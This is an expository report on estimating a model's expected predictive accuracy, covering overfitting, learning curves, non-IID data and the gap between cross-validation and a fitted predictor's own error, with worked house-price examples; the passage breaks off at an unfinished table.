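# Estimating a model's expected predictive accuracy, and how this ties model selection to classical estimation theory

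## Models, fitted predictors and estimates

Model selection is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with choosing between ways of learning from data. Often the analyst wants the option that will best predict new cases. The analyst doesn't know how well each option will predict and has to estimate this from a limited set of observations, just as one might estimate the average income in a country. Classical statistics has long had standards for judging such estimates. Lin (2024), in *Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning*, argues that those standards carry over to model selection, because someone choosing between models faces an estimation problem.

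### A line or a curve

*CS229 Lecture Notes* (Ma and Ng, 2026), the text of a Stanford course, starts with the living areas and prices of 47 houses in Portland, Oregon. The task is to predict the price of another house in the city from its living area.

A straight line, price = β₀ + β₁ × area, is the obvious first choice for predicting price from area. The two coefficients are adjustable, so the formula describes a family of lines. Adding a term in the square of the area gives a family of curves of degree 2, and including all powers up to the fifth gives a family with six coefficients. Making a prediction requires a procedure that uses the data to choose one member of the family. The usual procedure is least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual prices. Here, a *model* means the family of prediction rules together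 with the procedure that fits one of them to data.

On the 47 houses, least squares gives the line 71.27 + 0.1345 × area, in thousands of dollars. This line is a *fitted predictor*, the single prediction rule that a model yields on a particular data set. Its coefficients are fixed, so it predicts about 354,000 dollars for any house of 2,104 square feet. Another 47 houses would have produced a somewhat different line from the same model. Adding the number of bedrooms as an input changes the model, and Ma and Ng then get 89.60 + 0.1392 × area − 8.738 × bedrooms.

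Terminology varies in the literature. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) use "algorithm" for what this report calls a model, and define it as a map from a data set of any size to a prediction function. They call that function the fitted model. Lin uses "model" only for the family, and counts neural networks as models of the same kind as the polynomials, with the strengths of the connections between neurons as the coefficients, so a trained network is a fitted predictor.

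A *loss* is a number that scores one prediction against the outcome. For prices it might be the squared error or the absolute error. Where the answer is yes or no (does this picture show a cat?), a common choice is 0 for right and 1 for wrong. These are the squared losses of the fitted line on the five houses that Ma and Ng list, with prices in thousands of dollars:

| Living area (sq ft) | Price | Prediction | Squared loss |
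|---|---|---|---|
| 2,104 | 400 | 354.3 | 2,092 |
| 1,600 | 330 | 286.5 | 1,895 |
| 2,400 | 369 | 394.1 | 629 |
| 1,416 | 232 | 261.7 | 883 |
| 3,000 | 540 | 474.8 | 4,255 |

The average squared loss is about 1,951 in squared thousands of dollars, which corresponds to an error of about 44,000 dollars. The largest house accounts for 44% of the total squared loss on these five houses but only 31% of the total absolute loss, so squaring the errors gives more weight to the occasional large one.

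Averaging the same calculation over all 47 houses gives the *training error*, which is the average loss of a fitted predictor on the data used to fit it.

### Overfitting

Comparing training errors cannot settle the choice between the line and the curves. Every straight line is also a member of the degree 5 family, with the four extra coefficients at zero, so the least-squares fit from the larger family never has a higher training error than the line and nearly always has a lower one. With six coefficients, a curve can pass exactly through any six points that have different areas, so its training error is zero whatever the prices are.

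Ma and Ng compare how three models predict new data, using artificial data generated from a known quadratic curve plus random noise. The best straight line does badly on both the training points and new ones. Even unlimited data without noise would not help, because no line can follow a quadratic curve. The polynomial of degree 5 has zero training error but a large error on new points, and fitting it to three data sets from the same source gives three quite different curves. The quadratic model has a small error on both the training points and new ones.

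The polynomial of degree 5 has a low training error but a high error on new data, which is called *overfitting*. The line has a high error on both, which is called *underfitting*. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces the gap between training error and error on new data to noise in the training data, which enters once when the analyst fits the predictor and again when the analyst scores it on the same points. Suppose two bidders pushed the price of one Portland house 30,000 dollars above what it would normally fetch. A flexible curve bends up towards that sale. This lowers the loss on that house, and therefore the training error, but makes the prediction worse for the next house of the same size.

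Counting a model's coefficients is not enough to judge how well it will predict, because accuracy also depends on how much data the model learns from and on the process that generates the data. In the example, the model with the fewest coefficients was one of the two that failed. The polynomial of degree 5 also did badly, but only because it had too little data. Ma and Ng's fit to a very large data set nearly recovers the true curve. They also describe a pattern called double descent. As the number of coefficients grows, the error on new data often falls, rises to a peak when there are roughly as many coefficients as training examples, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier low point.

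### Where the data come from

We can't infer anything about the next house from 47 earlier ones unless something links them. Statisticians link them with a *probability distribution*, which the textbook chapter *1.2 Inferential Analysis* describes as a "machine" that generates data. For house prices, each run of the machine produces one pair, an area and a price, and the distribution determines how often each kind of pair appears. Two houses with the same area can have different prices.

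Data are *independent and identically distributed*, or IID, if every data point comes from the same distribution and no data point influences another. *1.2 Inferential Analysis* accepts this assumption for an observational study of cancer, where one patient's illness does not affect the next patient's, but rejects it for a highly infectious disease, where it does. House sales are an intermediate case. In a fast-rising market, the distribution of prices changes from month to month, and a record sale can lead neighbours to ask for more. The theory of model selection still mostly assumes IID data, and its guarantees depend on how well that assumption holds.

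The true distribution is unknown. A *possible world* $\theta$ is a way things might be that fixes the true distribution of the data, and $\Theta$ is the set of worlds compatible with what the inquirer assumes. The less the inquirer assumes, the larger $\Theta$ is. In Lin's example, an urn holds exactly 100 marbles, an unknown number of them red, so $\Theta$ contains 101 worlds, one for each number of red marbles from 0 to 100. If the inquirer knows only that the urn holds at most 100 marbles, $\Theta$ contains more worlds.

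For the comparison of prediction models Lin wants $\Theta$ to be very large, with little more behind it than IID data and a smooth distribution. In most of those worlds price does not depend on area along a straight line, or along a polynomial of any degree. The line can be a candidate anyway. To use it, one need not believe that it is true, only that it may predict well. (Statisticians also have the term "statistical model", which in *1.2 Inferential Analysis* means the set of possible distributions. That corresponds to $\Theta$, and has to be kept apart from the family of lines.)

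### Estimating an unknown quantity

The mean price $\mu$ of a house in the city is an easier unknown to start with than a model's accuracy. It is an *estimand*, the quantity that the inquirer wants to estimate, and it has a definite value in each possible world. An *estimator* is a rule that turns data into an estimate. The most natural estimator of $\mu$ is the sample mean, the sum of the $N$ prices in the data divided by $N$. An estimate is the number that the estimator produces, such as 341,000 dollars.

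The estimate depends on which houses happened to be sampled, even though the estimator is a fixed rule. Nobody can tell whether a single estimate is good just by looking at it, so statisticians judge the estimator by how its estimates would be distributed if they repeatedly drew new samples from the same population.

The *bias* of an estimator is the average of those estimates minus the true value. An estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero in every world of $\Theta$. The definition covers every world because the inquirer does not know which one is actual. The sample mean is unbiased because each price has mean $\mu$, so the average of $N$ prices also has mean $\mu$, whatever $\mu$ is.

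An estimator can be right on average and still be poor, because its estimates may be widely spread. *Variance* measures this spread as the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. If a single price has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of $N$ independent prices has variance $N\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $N$ divides the variance by $N^2$, so the sample mean has variance $\sigma^2/N$. *8.2.1 Evaluating Estimators*, a page of an online probability textbook, compares the sample mean with a rule that reports only the first observation. Both are unbiased, but the second has variance $\sigma^2$ however much data there is.

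Suppose that individual prices have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 120,000 dollars and that there are 100 sales. Estimates by the lazy rule then have a standard deviation of 120,000 dollars, and estimates by the sample mean have a standard deviation of 12,000 dollars. Statisticians call the standard deviation of an estimator its standard error. Halving the sample mean's standard error takes four times as many sales.

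The *mean squared error* of an estimator puts bias and variance on one scale. It is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and for any estimator $\hat\mu$ it splits exactly in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(\hat\mu-\mu)^2\big] \;=\; \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\hat\mu) \;+\; \big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[\hat\mu]-\mu\big)^2$$

The mean squared error $\mathbb{E}_\theta[(\hat\mu-\mu)^2]$ equals variance plus squared bias, where $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is the average over repetitions in world $\theta$. This follows because, for any random quantity $Z$, the mean of $Z^2$ equals the variance of $Z$ plus the square of its mean. Let $Z$ be the error $\hat\mu-\mu$, whose mean is the bias. Within one world $\mu$ is constant, so subtracting it shifts every estimate equally without changing their spread, and the error has the same variance as the estimator.

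The sample mean has no bias, so its mean squared error is $\sigma^2/N$, as an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture shows. The next lecture in the series introduces an estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero. Its variance is zero and its squared bias is $\mu^2$, so it has the smaller mean squared error in any world where $\mu$ is close enough to zero. The same reasoning applies to an estate agent who answers "350,000 dollars" to every question about the mean price. With the figures above, the agent beats the sample mean of 100 sales in exactly those worlds where the true mean lies within 12,000 dollars of 350,000. Since neither estimator is better in every world, a judgment about an estimator always refers to a range of worlds, and some bias can be worth accepting if it reduces the variance enough.

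The terms mean squared error, bias and variance can be confusing because they apply to both estimators and predictors. In the definitions above, they describe an estimator, which is a rule for guessing a fixed unknown quantity. Machine learning texts, including Ma and Ng's, also use them to describe a *predictor*, whose target is a quantity such as the price of a house.

### What has to be estimated

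Let $M$ be a model, such as straight lines fitted by least squares. The analyst does not know how well $M$ or any competing model would predict the prices of new houses, and has to estimate this for each one from the same limited data set used to fit the models.

The number of data points available, $N$, can differ from $n$, the size of the training set for which we want to know the model's accuracy. In Portland, $N = 47$, but a firm that has only those 47 sales now and will soon have 500 wants to know how $M$ performs with $n = 500$. We measure accuracy by expected error, which is roughly the loss to expect on a new data point, so lower is better.

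Akaike's criterion and cross-validation are both estimators of predictive accuracy, so each has a bias and a variance, as the sample mean does. But predictive accuracy is harder to estimate than a mean price. Each sale in the file is a direct observation of a price, and averaging these prices is enough to estimate the mean. The file contains no observations of a model's error on new houses, because measuring that error requires fitting the model first and then testing it on houses that were not used in the fit.

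## What a model's expected predictive accuracy is

A straight line fitted to 10 house sales will usually predict worse than one fitted to 10,000. It will also predict better in a city where prices rise steadily with area than in a city where they don't. Lin puts the general point in words: with IID data, a model has a well-defined expected predictive accuracy relative to a training sample size $n$ and a possible world $\theta$. Luo and Barber write it out as an expected error. With $M$ for the model and $\ell$ for the loss, it is

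$$R_n(M,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell\big(\hat f_n(X_{n+1}),\,Y_{n+1}\big)\big],\qquad \hat f_n=M\big((X_1,Y_1),\dots,(X_n,Y_n);\,\xi\big)$$

Each pair $(X_i, Y_i)$ is one data point, such as the area and price of one house. The model takes $n$ of these pairs as its training set and returns the fitted predictor $\hat f_n$. We then give that predictor the area $X_{n+1}$ of one more house and use $\ell$ to score its prediction against the price $Y_{n+1}$. All $n+1$ pairs are independent draws from the true distribution in world $\theta$.

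The symbol $\xi$ stands for a random seed. Training a neural network usually involves chance, for instance in the order it processes the data, so two runs on the same 47 houses can produce different predictors. Luo and Barber represent all of this chance with one extra input, a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of the data. A model without randomness, such as least squares, doesn't use this input, so the same houses always give the same line.

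The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ averages over the training set, the seed and the new data point. Suppose we could draw unlimited data from world $\theta$. We could draw $n$ houses, pick a seed, fit the model, draw one more house and record the loss, then repeat the process with a new seed and new houses. As the number of rounds grows, the average recorded loss approaches $R_n(M,\theta)$. Each round produces a new predictor, so this average describes the model, and the error of any one predictor may be well above or below it.

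If the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, $R_n(M,\theta)$ is the probability that $M$ gets the next case wrong after training on $n$ examples. If the loss is squared error on house prices, $R_n(M,\theta)$ is measured in squared dollars. The notation omits the loss, but changing the loss changes the value and sometimes the ranking of models. The loss can also differ from the quantity that the fitting procedure minimizes. For example, an analyst can fit a line by least squares and score it by absolute error.

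### Predicting zero or predicting the sample mean

We can calculate the expected error by hand in a simple case with no inputs, where each outcome is a house's sale price minus its asking price. The outcomes are independent, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss is squared error. We compare a model that always predicts 0 with one that predicts the mean $\bar Y_n$ of the $n$ training outcomes.

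The expected error of the first model is the mean of $Y_{n+1}^2$, which equals the variance plus the squared mean:

$$R_n(\text{zero},\theta)=\sigma^2+\mu^2$$

The second model misses by $Y_{n+1}-\bar Y_n$. Both terms have mean $\mu$, so the difference has mean zero and its expected square is just its variance. The new outcome is independent of the training outcomes, so the variances add:

$$R_n(\text{sample mean},\theta)=\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

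Both errors contain $\sigma^2$, which even someone who knew the true distribution could not avoid. The other terms, $\mu^2$ and $\sigma^2/n$, are the mean squared errors of zero and of the sample mean as estimators of $\mu$. With $\sigma=1$, some values are:

| $\mu$ | $n$ | Error when always predicting 0 | Error when predicting the sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
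| 0.1 | 20 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 1.01 | 1.005 |

The sample mean has lower error than always predicting 0 exactly when $n > \sigma^2/\mu^2$. This requires at least 12 examples if $\mu$ is 0.3, and more than 100 if $\mu$ is 0.1. So the better model depends on both $n$ and $\mu$, and at $n=20$ the sample mean is better only if $\mu$ is 0.3. Although the true mean is not 0 in either case, always predicting 0 is better until there is enough data to estimate the mean well.

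The analyst usually knows which $n$ matters, but not which world is the actual one.

### Learning curves

A model's *learning curve* is the plot of $R_n(M,\theta)$ against $n$, with the model and the world held fixed. A model that always predicts 0 has a flat curve. The sample mean's curve falls towards $\sigma^2$ and crosses the flat one at $n=\sigma^2/\mu^2$.

With real data, nobody can calculate the learning curve, but repeated runs give a rough picture of it. In *Seer*, Kadie (1995) repeatedly split collections of diagnosed cases into training and test examples, ran a program that learns classification rules, and plotted each run's accuracy as a dot. The dots scatter because each run has different training and test cases, and the learning curve runs through the middle of them. In one plot, 218 training examples gave an accuracy close to 78.8%.

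Learning curves often cross in practice too. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) describes a study in which Perlich and colleagues compared decision trees with logistic regression, a simpler method for yes-or-no outcomes. The curves crossed on 15 of 36 data sets, where logistic regression did better with small samples and trees did better with large ones. A benchmark that scores each model at a single sample size cannot detect a crossing. Averaging the error over several sample sizes doesn't fix this, because two curves that cross can have the same average.

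A curve can also stay high for a long time, even when the model has the right form. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact error of least squares in a world where the outcome is a linear function of $p$ features plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The features are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. If the model uses all the features that matter, and $n$ is at least $p+2$, then

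$$R_n(M,\theta)=\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

Belkin and colleagues credit this part of the result to Breiman and Freedman (1983). For 20 features the error is $\sigma^2(1+20/(n-21))$, which is $6\sigma^2$ at $n=25$ and $1.25\sigma^2$ at $n=100$. At $n=25$, five sixths of the error comes from errors in the estimated coefficients, even though there are more examples than coefficients and the true function belongs to the family.

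With 19, 20 or 21 examples, the expected error is infinite, even though each training set gives a predictor with a finite error. Some training sets barely determine some combination of the coefficients, and least squares then gives enormous estimates. Such sets are rare, but their errors are large enough to make the average infinite.

With fewer than 20 examples, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues take the one with the smallest sum of squares. The error then depends on the size of the true coefficients as well. Suppose their squares add up to $10\sigma^2$. Always predicting 0 has an error of $11\sigma^2$ in this world, and for least squares their formula gives:

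| Training examples | Expected error, in units of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 |
| 13 | 6.7 |
| 18 | 20 |
| 19 to 21 | infinite |
| 22 | 21 |
| 24 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 1.25 |

Here the model predicts better with 13 examples than with 24, and with 18 or 22 it does worse than ignoring the data and predicting 0. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same pattern with 1,000 features, in which error falls, rises to a peak at 1,000 examples, and then falls again.

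It would be easy to dismiss this as a peculiarity of an artificial world. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, looked for it in real data by measuring learning curves for a wide range of classification methods. On 72 curated data sets, about 11% of the curves got significantly worse somewhere as the training set grew. Their test could wrongly flag up to 5% of curves in the worst case, so noise alone does not explain the figure. The problem is concentrated in certain models. Yan and colleagues found irregular curves in 1.5% of cases for decision trees and in 38% for linear discriminant analysis, a classifier closely related to least squares. Its error peaks at the same place, where the number of examples is about equal to the number of features. (The percentages for single models also include curves that break the rule of diminishing returns, for instance with a sudden improvement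 after a long plateau.)

About 7% of the curves ended significantly above an earlier low point. Some of these might come down again with more data, but in theory a curve can rise and never come back down. Viering and Loog explain that this requires both a family that does not contain the truth and a fitting procedure that minimizes something other than the loss used for scoring. Many classifiers are at risk because the number of mistakes is hard to minimize directly, so their fitting procedures minimize a smoother substitute.

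Viering and Loog also asked whether maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, always improves with more data when the family does contain the truth. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) shows that it does for several standard families, including normal distributions with unknown variance. GPT-5.2 Pro and an unreleased variant of it produced the proofs. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the fitted distribution assigned to the new data point. For a normal distribution with a known mean and unknown variance, the expected loss is infinite with one or two data points, then falls with every further point, by less each time. The excess over the best achievable loss depends only on $n$, not on the true variance. The result requires the data to be normal.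 Sellke and Yin cite an earlier example in which the data follow another distribution and the same method gets worse with more data.

### The world and the set of worlds

In the example with zero and the sample mean, we needed only $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to calculate both errors. Worlds can also differ in other ways, such as how often large gaps occur. Each of these two models has the same squared error in any two worlds with the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but its absolute error may differ between them. Each world is a point in $\Theta$ and has one value of $R_n(M,\theta)$ for a given model and $n$.

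On Lin's reading, which is not the only one, the inquirer's assumptions determine $\Theta$. These assumptions sometimes settle the choice of model before the inquirer looks at any data. Suppose the inquirer assumes that $\sigma=1$ and that $\mu$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. At $n=20$, always predicting 0 then has the lower error in every world of $\Theta$, because $\mu^2$ is at most 0.01 and $\sigma^2/n$ is 0.05.

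If $\mu$ may lie anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3, neither model is better in every world. The sample mean is better in worlds where $\mu$ is more than about 0.22 away from zero and worse where it is closer, so the inquirer has to learn from the data which kind of world this is. When $\Theta$ is as large as Lin wants it for model selection, one model is unlikely to be better in every world.

One could try to remove $\theta$ by averaging the error over all the worlds, giving each a weight. For Bayesian statisticians, the natural weight is the prior, the probability they assign to each world before seeing data. But the average can behave quite differently from the error in a single world, as a coin example in Viering and Loog's review shows. A Bayesian predictor starts with equal weight on every possible bias of a coin, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2. After one flip, it gives a probability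 of 2/3 to the side that came up.

If the coin is fair, observing the flip makes the model's expected loss higher. Without it, the logarithmic loss on the next flip would certainly be 0.693. With it, the loss is 0.405 if the same side comes up again and 1.099 if it doesn't, which averages 0.752. Averaged over all the possible biases, however, the flip lowers the expected loss from 0.693 to 0.637. Both calculations are right, but only the first gives $R_n(M,\theta)$ for the fair coin. Someone who wants to know how a model will do on a particular coin needs the value for that coin's actual bias, which may be far from the average over biases.

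### What the IID assumption contributes

The formula for $R_n(M,\theta)$ relies on the data being IID. All data points have the same distribution, so the training and test data in a given world share a single distribution. The points are also independent, so it doesn't matter which $n$ houses are in the training set or which house comes next. The expected error therefore depends only on the model, the sample size and the world.

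Suppose first that outcomes are not all independent. Houses in the same neighbourhood share influences such as a good school, so any two outcomes there have a correlation of $\rho=0.2$, while houses in different neighbourhoods are unrelated. We keep $\sigma=1$ and train on $n=20$ sales from one randomly chosen neighbourhood. The expected error of the sample mean is then $(1-\rho)(1+1/n)=0.84$ for another house in that neighbourhood and $1+1/n+\rho(1-1/n)=1.24$ for a house elsewhere. The IID formula gives 1.05, which is wrong for both. If $\mu=0.3$, always predicting 0 has an expected error of 1.09 in either place, so the sample mean is the better model within the neighbourhood, but predicting 0 is better elsewhere.

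A similar problem arises when the test population differs from the training population. Suppose the training outcomes have mean $\mu$, and the new ones have the same variance but mean $\mu+\delta$. The error of the sample mean becomes $\sigma^2+\sigma^2/n+\delta^2$. More training data shrinks the second term but not the third. For example, if we train on 20 outcomes from a population with mean 0.3 and variance 1, then predict outcomes in a city where the mean is 0, the sample mean has an error of 1.14, while always predicting 0 has an error of 1.00. On the original population, the sample mean had the lower error.

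We can still define an expected error in this case, but $\theta$ must fix two distributions, one for training and one for testing. We can't learn anything about $\delta$ from observations of the training distribution unless we assume something about how the two are related.

Adding data from a different population can increase the expected error. Suppose a firm has 5 local sales and adds sales from another city, where the mean is higher by 0.6. It predicts local outcomes with the mean of the whole pool, again with $\sigma=1$. With the local sales alone, the expected error is 1.20. Adding 3 outside sales lowers it slightly, to 1.18, because the larger sample reduces the variance by more than the squared bias it adds. Adding 20 instead raises it to 1.27. Machine learning researchers call this *negative transfer*, and Viering and Loog count it among the ways a learning curve can get worse with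 more data.

Data ordered in time cause trouble even if every sale comes from the same city. Let there be one sale a month, let the mean outcome rise by 0.1 each month, and predict next month's outcome by the average of the last $n$ months. That average lags $(n+1)/2$ months behind, so for $\sigma=1$ the expected error is

$$1+\frac{1}{n}+\left(0.1\times\frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2$$

The expected error in predicting next month's sales is 1.29 with 5 months of data and 2.15 with 20, because the older sales come from a market that has since changed. The expected error also depends on which month we predict. Suppose we have 21 months of sales, lose the record of one month at random, and estimate it with the average of the other 20. The expected error is 1.45, because the missing month usually has neighbours on both sides. Both tasks use 20 months of training data with the same trend, but an analyst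 who used 1.45 as the expected error for next month would be far too optimistic.

Error can rise as a time series gets longer even without a trend in the mean. Viering and Loog cite an example by Meng and Xie in which the model has an adequate form and only the noise distribution changes from one step to the next, yet the error of least squares still rises. Fitting by maximum likelihood, which can account for the changing noise, removes the problem.

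## The accuracy of a model and of the one predictor it produced

The expected error $R_n(M,\theta)$ averages over training sets, but an analyst has only one, such as the 47 Portland sales. We write the error of the predictor fitted to that one set as

$$R(\hat f_n,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell(\hat f_n(X),Y)\,\big|\,\hat f_n\big]$$

where $(X,Y)$ is a new data point and the vertical bar means that the predictor stays fixed while we average over new data points. Averaging $R(\hat f_n,\theta)$ over training sets and random seeds gives $R_n(M,\theta)$ again.

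A third quantity, $R_X$, lies between these two. It holds the areas of the 47 houses fixed and averages over the prices they might have sold for. If all 47 houses were about the same size, the data would barely determine the slope, and most lines fitted to them would predict badly for a much larger house. Lines fitted to a sample with widely spread areas predict better on average.

| Quantity | What stays fixed | What we average over, besides the new data point |
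|---|---|---|
| $R_n(M,\theta)$ | The sample size | Areas and prices in the training set |
| $R_X$ | The areas | Prices in the training set |
| $R(\hat f_n,\theta)$ | The areas and the prices | Nothing |

### Who needs which

Luo and Barber pose the top and bottom rows of this table as two questions: how well does an algorithm perform on data from some distribution, and how well does this fitted model perform on such data? They complain that people treat the questions as interchangeable. For example, a researcher may claim that logistic regression works well on a problem based on the score of one fitted predictor on held-out data.

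A hospital about to use a diagnostic rule needs to know how often that rule will be wrong. It doesn't matter to the hospital if the same method would have produced a worse rule from other patients' data. A researcher who proposes a new method needs its average error rate over possible training sets, because readers will apply the method to their own data rather than use the predictor from the paper.

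A model can have the higher expected accuracy and still usually produce the less accurate predictor. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) trained two pretrained language networks, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 Yelp reviews, and repeated this with many different training sets. BERT had slightly better mean accuracy, but when they compared one trained network of each kind, XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70 to 85% of runs, even with extra test data. XLM-RoBERTa sometimes fails to learn the task, which lowers its mean accuracy. Someone who can test the trained network and discard a failure might reasonably choose XLM-RoBERTa, although its expected error is higher.

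### A lucky sample mean

The model that predicts the mean of its training outcomes shows how far the quantities can differ. With $n=20$ and $\sigma=1$ its expected error is 1.05. A predictor fitted to one training set always outputs the number $\bar Y_n$, and its error is

$$R(\hat f_n,\theta)=\sigma^2+(\bar Y_n-\mu)^2$$

The error is 1.00 if the sample mean equals $\mu$ and 1.16 if it is off by 0.4. For normal data, the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.22, so about 7% of training sets give an error of 1.16 or more. The error is below the average of 1.05 for 68% of training sets.

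Could the analyst find out from the 20 outcomes whether this was a lucky sample? The obvious thing to try is cross-validation, in its leave-one-out form: predict each outcome by the mean of the other 19 and average the squared errors. The prediction for outcome $i$ misses by $\frac{n}{n-1}(Y_i-\bar Y_n)$, so the estimate works out as

$$\hat R=\frac{n}{n-1}\,s^2,\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-\bar Y_n)^2$$

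The estimate depends on the data only through the sample variance $s^2$. If the sample mean equals $\mu$, adding 0.4 to all 20 outcomes raises the predictor's error from 1.00 to 1.16. The estimate doesn't change, because the outcomes are as far from their new mean as they were from the old one.

For normal data, the sample variance and the sample mean are independent, so a low cross-validation estimate is just as likely when the sample mean is far from the true mean as when it is close. Cross-validation still works as an estimate of $R_n$, with a mean squared error of 0.117, compared with 0.122 as an estimate of this one predictor's error. The difference, 0.005, is the variance of the predictor's error from one training set to another.

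The independence is specific to normal data. With outcomes from a double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails, the estimate and the predictor's error have a correlation of about 0.2 at $n=20$, so the estimate gives only a little information about the error.

Unlike $R_n(M,\theta)$, the error of the fitted predictor isn't strictly an estimand, because within one world it changes with the houses in the sample. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) therefore refers to *estimating* the average error but *predicting* the error of the fitted predictor, and describes a prediction interval as the desirable goal for the latter.

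### Least squares with many inputs

The same thing happens when the model has inputs. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022; journal version 2024) proved it in *Cross-validation* for least squares, assuming each outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normal noise with constant variance. Given the training inputs, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted predictor's error under squared loss (Theorem 1).

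The proof generalizes the trick of adding 0.4 to every outcome. If we add $x_i^\top\kappa$ to each outcome $y_i$, where $x_i$ holds the inputs of data point $i$ and $\kappa$ is any vector of coefficients, the fitted least-squares coefficients shift by $\kappa$, whichever part of the data we fit them to. Each prediction moves by as much as the outcome we compare it with, so the cross-validation estimate stays the same. Bates and colleagues call an estimator that this change leaves the same *linearly invariant*.

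Setting $\kappa$ to minus the coefficients fitted to the whole data set turns the outcomes into residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the fitted values. This doesn't change the estimate, so the estimate depends only on the residuals and the inputs. The error of the fitted predictor depends on the training data only through the fitted coefficients. For least squares with normal noise, the fitted coefficients and the residuals are known to be independent given the inputs. The estimate and the error are therefore independent given the inputs too, which completes the proof.

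Bates and colleagues restate the theorem by imagining that another researcher has a second data set with the same inputs as yours but freshly drawn outcomes. To estimate the error of the predictor fitted to your data, you have no reason to prefer cross-validation on your own data to cross-validation on the other researcher's.

Their Corollary 1 gives the price of using the estimate for the wrong quantity. For any linearly invariant estimate $\hat R$,

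$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R-R(\hat f_n,\theta))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R-R_X)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R(\hat f_n,\theta)\mid X)\big]$$

where $X$ stands for all the training inputs. The last term is the variance of the predictor's error when the inputs stay fixed and the outcomes vary. It can't be negative, so the estimate is never closer, in mean squared error, to the fitted predictor's error than to $R_X$.

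$R_n$, the quantity we wanted to know, is usually close to $R_X$. Bates and colleagues tested this with 100 observations and 20 independent standard normal features. They held a feature matrix (the table of inputs) fixed, drew 2,000 sets of outcomes for it, ran tenfold cross-validation on each, and repeated this with other feature matrices. The mean squared error of the cross-validation estimate was similar whether it was compared with $R_n$ or $R_X$, and clearly larger when it was compared with the fitted predictor's error.

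For this design, the least-squares formula in the previous section gives an expected error of $1.25\sigma^2$. Around that value, $R_X$ has a standard deviation of only $0.01\sigma^2$, while the error of the fitted predictor has a standard deviation of $0.09\sigma^2$. So nearly all the variation in the predictor's error comes from the outcomes rather than the inputs. The cross-validation estimate is noisier than either, with a standard deviation of roughly $0.2\sigma^2$, and by this calculation the extra term in Corollary 1 adds only about a fifth to its mean squared error.

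The distinction between a model's accuracy and that of its fitted predictor matters less as the data grow if the number of features is fixed, because the fitted predictor's error converges faster than the estimate does. The distinction still matters if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the estimate and the fitted predictor's error then goes to zero, even without holding the inputs fixed.

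The theorem also covers Mallows's $C_p$, which adds a penalty to the training error, and estimates from the bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled data. But it requires a least-squares fit, a truly linear relationship and normal noise. A method that shrinks its coefficients towards zero isn't linearly invariant, because adding $x_i^\top\kappa$ to the outcomes changes how much the shrinkage harms accuracy. For such methods there is only looser evidence. Bates and colleagues cite work from as early as 1995 observing that cross-validation only weakly tracks the error of the predictor at hand.

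Bates and colleagues' result also covers data splitting. This is compatible with Luo and Barber's claim that a held-out set can be used to estimate the fitted predictor's error, because the two claims concern different predictors. Suppose an analyst fits a line to 80 sales and scores it on 20 others. The score is an unbiased estimate of that line's error. Many analysts then refit on all 100 sales to avoid wasting data, and deploy the new line instead. Luo and Barber's claim applies to the first line, and Bates and colleagues' result applies to the second.

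### Estimating the error of one particular predictor

An analyst who keeps the original line has a noisy score for it, because the score comes from only 20 sales. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, try to improve that score with information from other splits of the same data.

They start with one split, which gives the predictor of interest and its held-out score $\hat R_0$. They then split the data at random many more times, fit and score a new predictor each time, and treat the true errors of all these predictors as draws from one normal distribution. The simpler of their two estimators is a weighted average,

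$$\frac{\hat R_0/v_0+\hat m/\hat\tau^2}{1/v_0+1/\hat\tau^2}$$

where $v_0$ is the estimated variance of the held-out score, $\hat m$ is the average score over all the splits, and $\hat\tau^2$ estimates how much the true errors differ between predictors. Suppose the held-out score is 1.30 with a standard error of 0.2, the average over all splits is 1.10, and the true errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights are then 25 and 100, and the estimate is 1.14. The other estimator is fully Bayesian and also allows for the overlap between test sets.

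Pan and colleagues simulated 150 observations with 50 features, of which four mattered, and fitted them with the lasso, a form of least squares that sets many coefficients to zero. They used 39 extra splits and repeated the procedure 299 times. With a small test set, the average over splits was closer to the particular predictor's error than that predictor's own held-out score was. With a large test set and a small training set, the held-out score was closer. Both combined estimators roughly matched or beat the better of the two at every size. The Bayesian 95% intervals contained the true error in 89 to 95% of cases.

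They also used real records of hourly bike rentals. They drew 300 of the 17,379 records for training and validation and used the rest to measure the true error. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on 80 records had a true mean squared error of 17,665. These are the average absolute errors in estimating it, with the other 220 records held out:

| Estimator | Average absolute error |
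|---|---|
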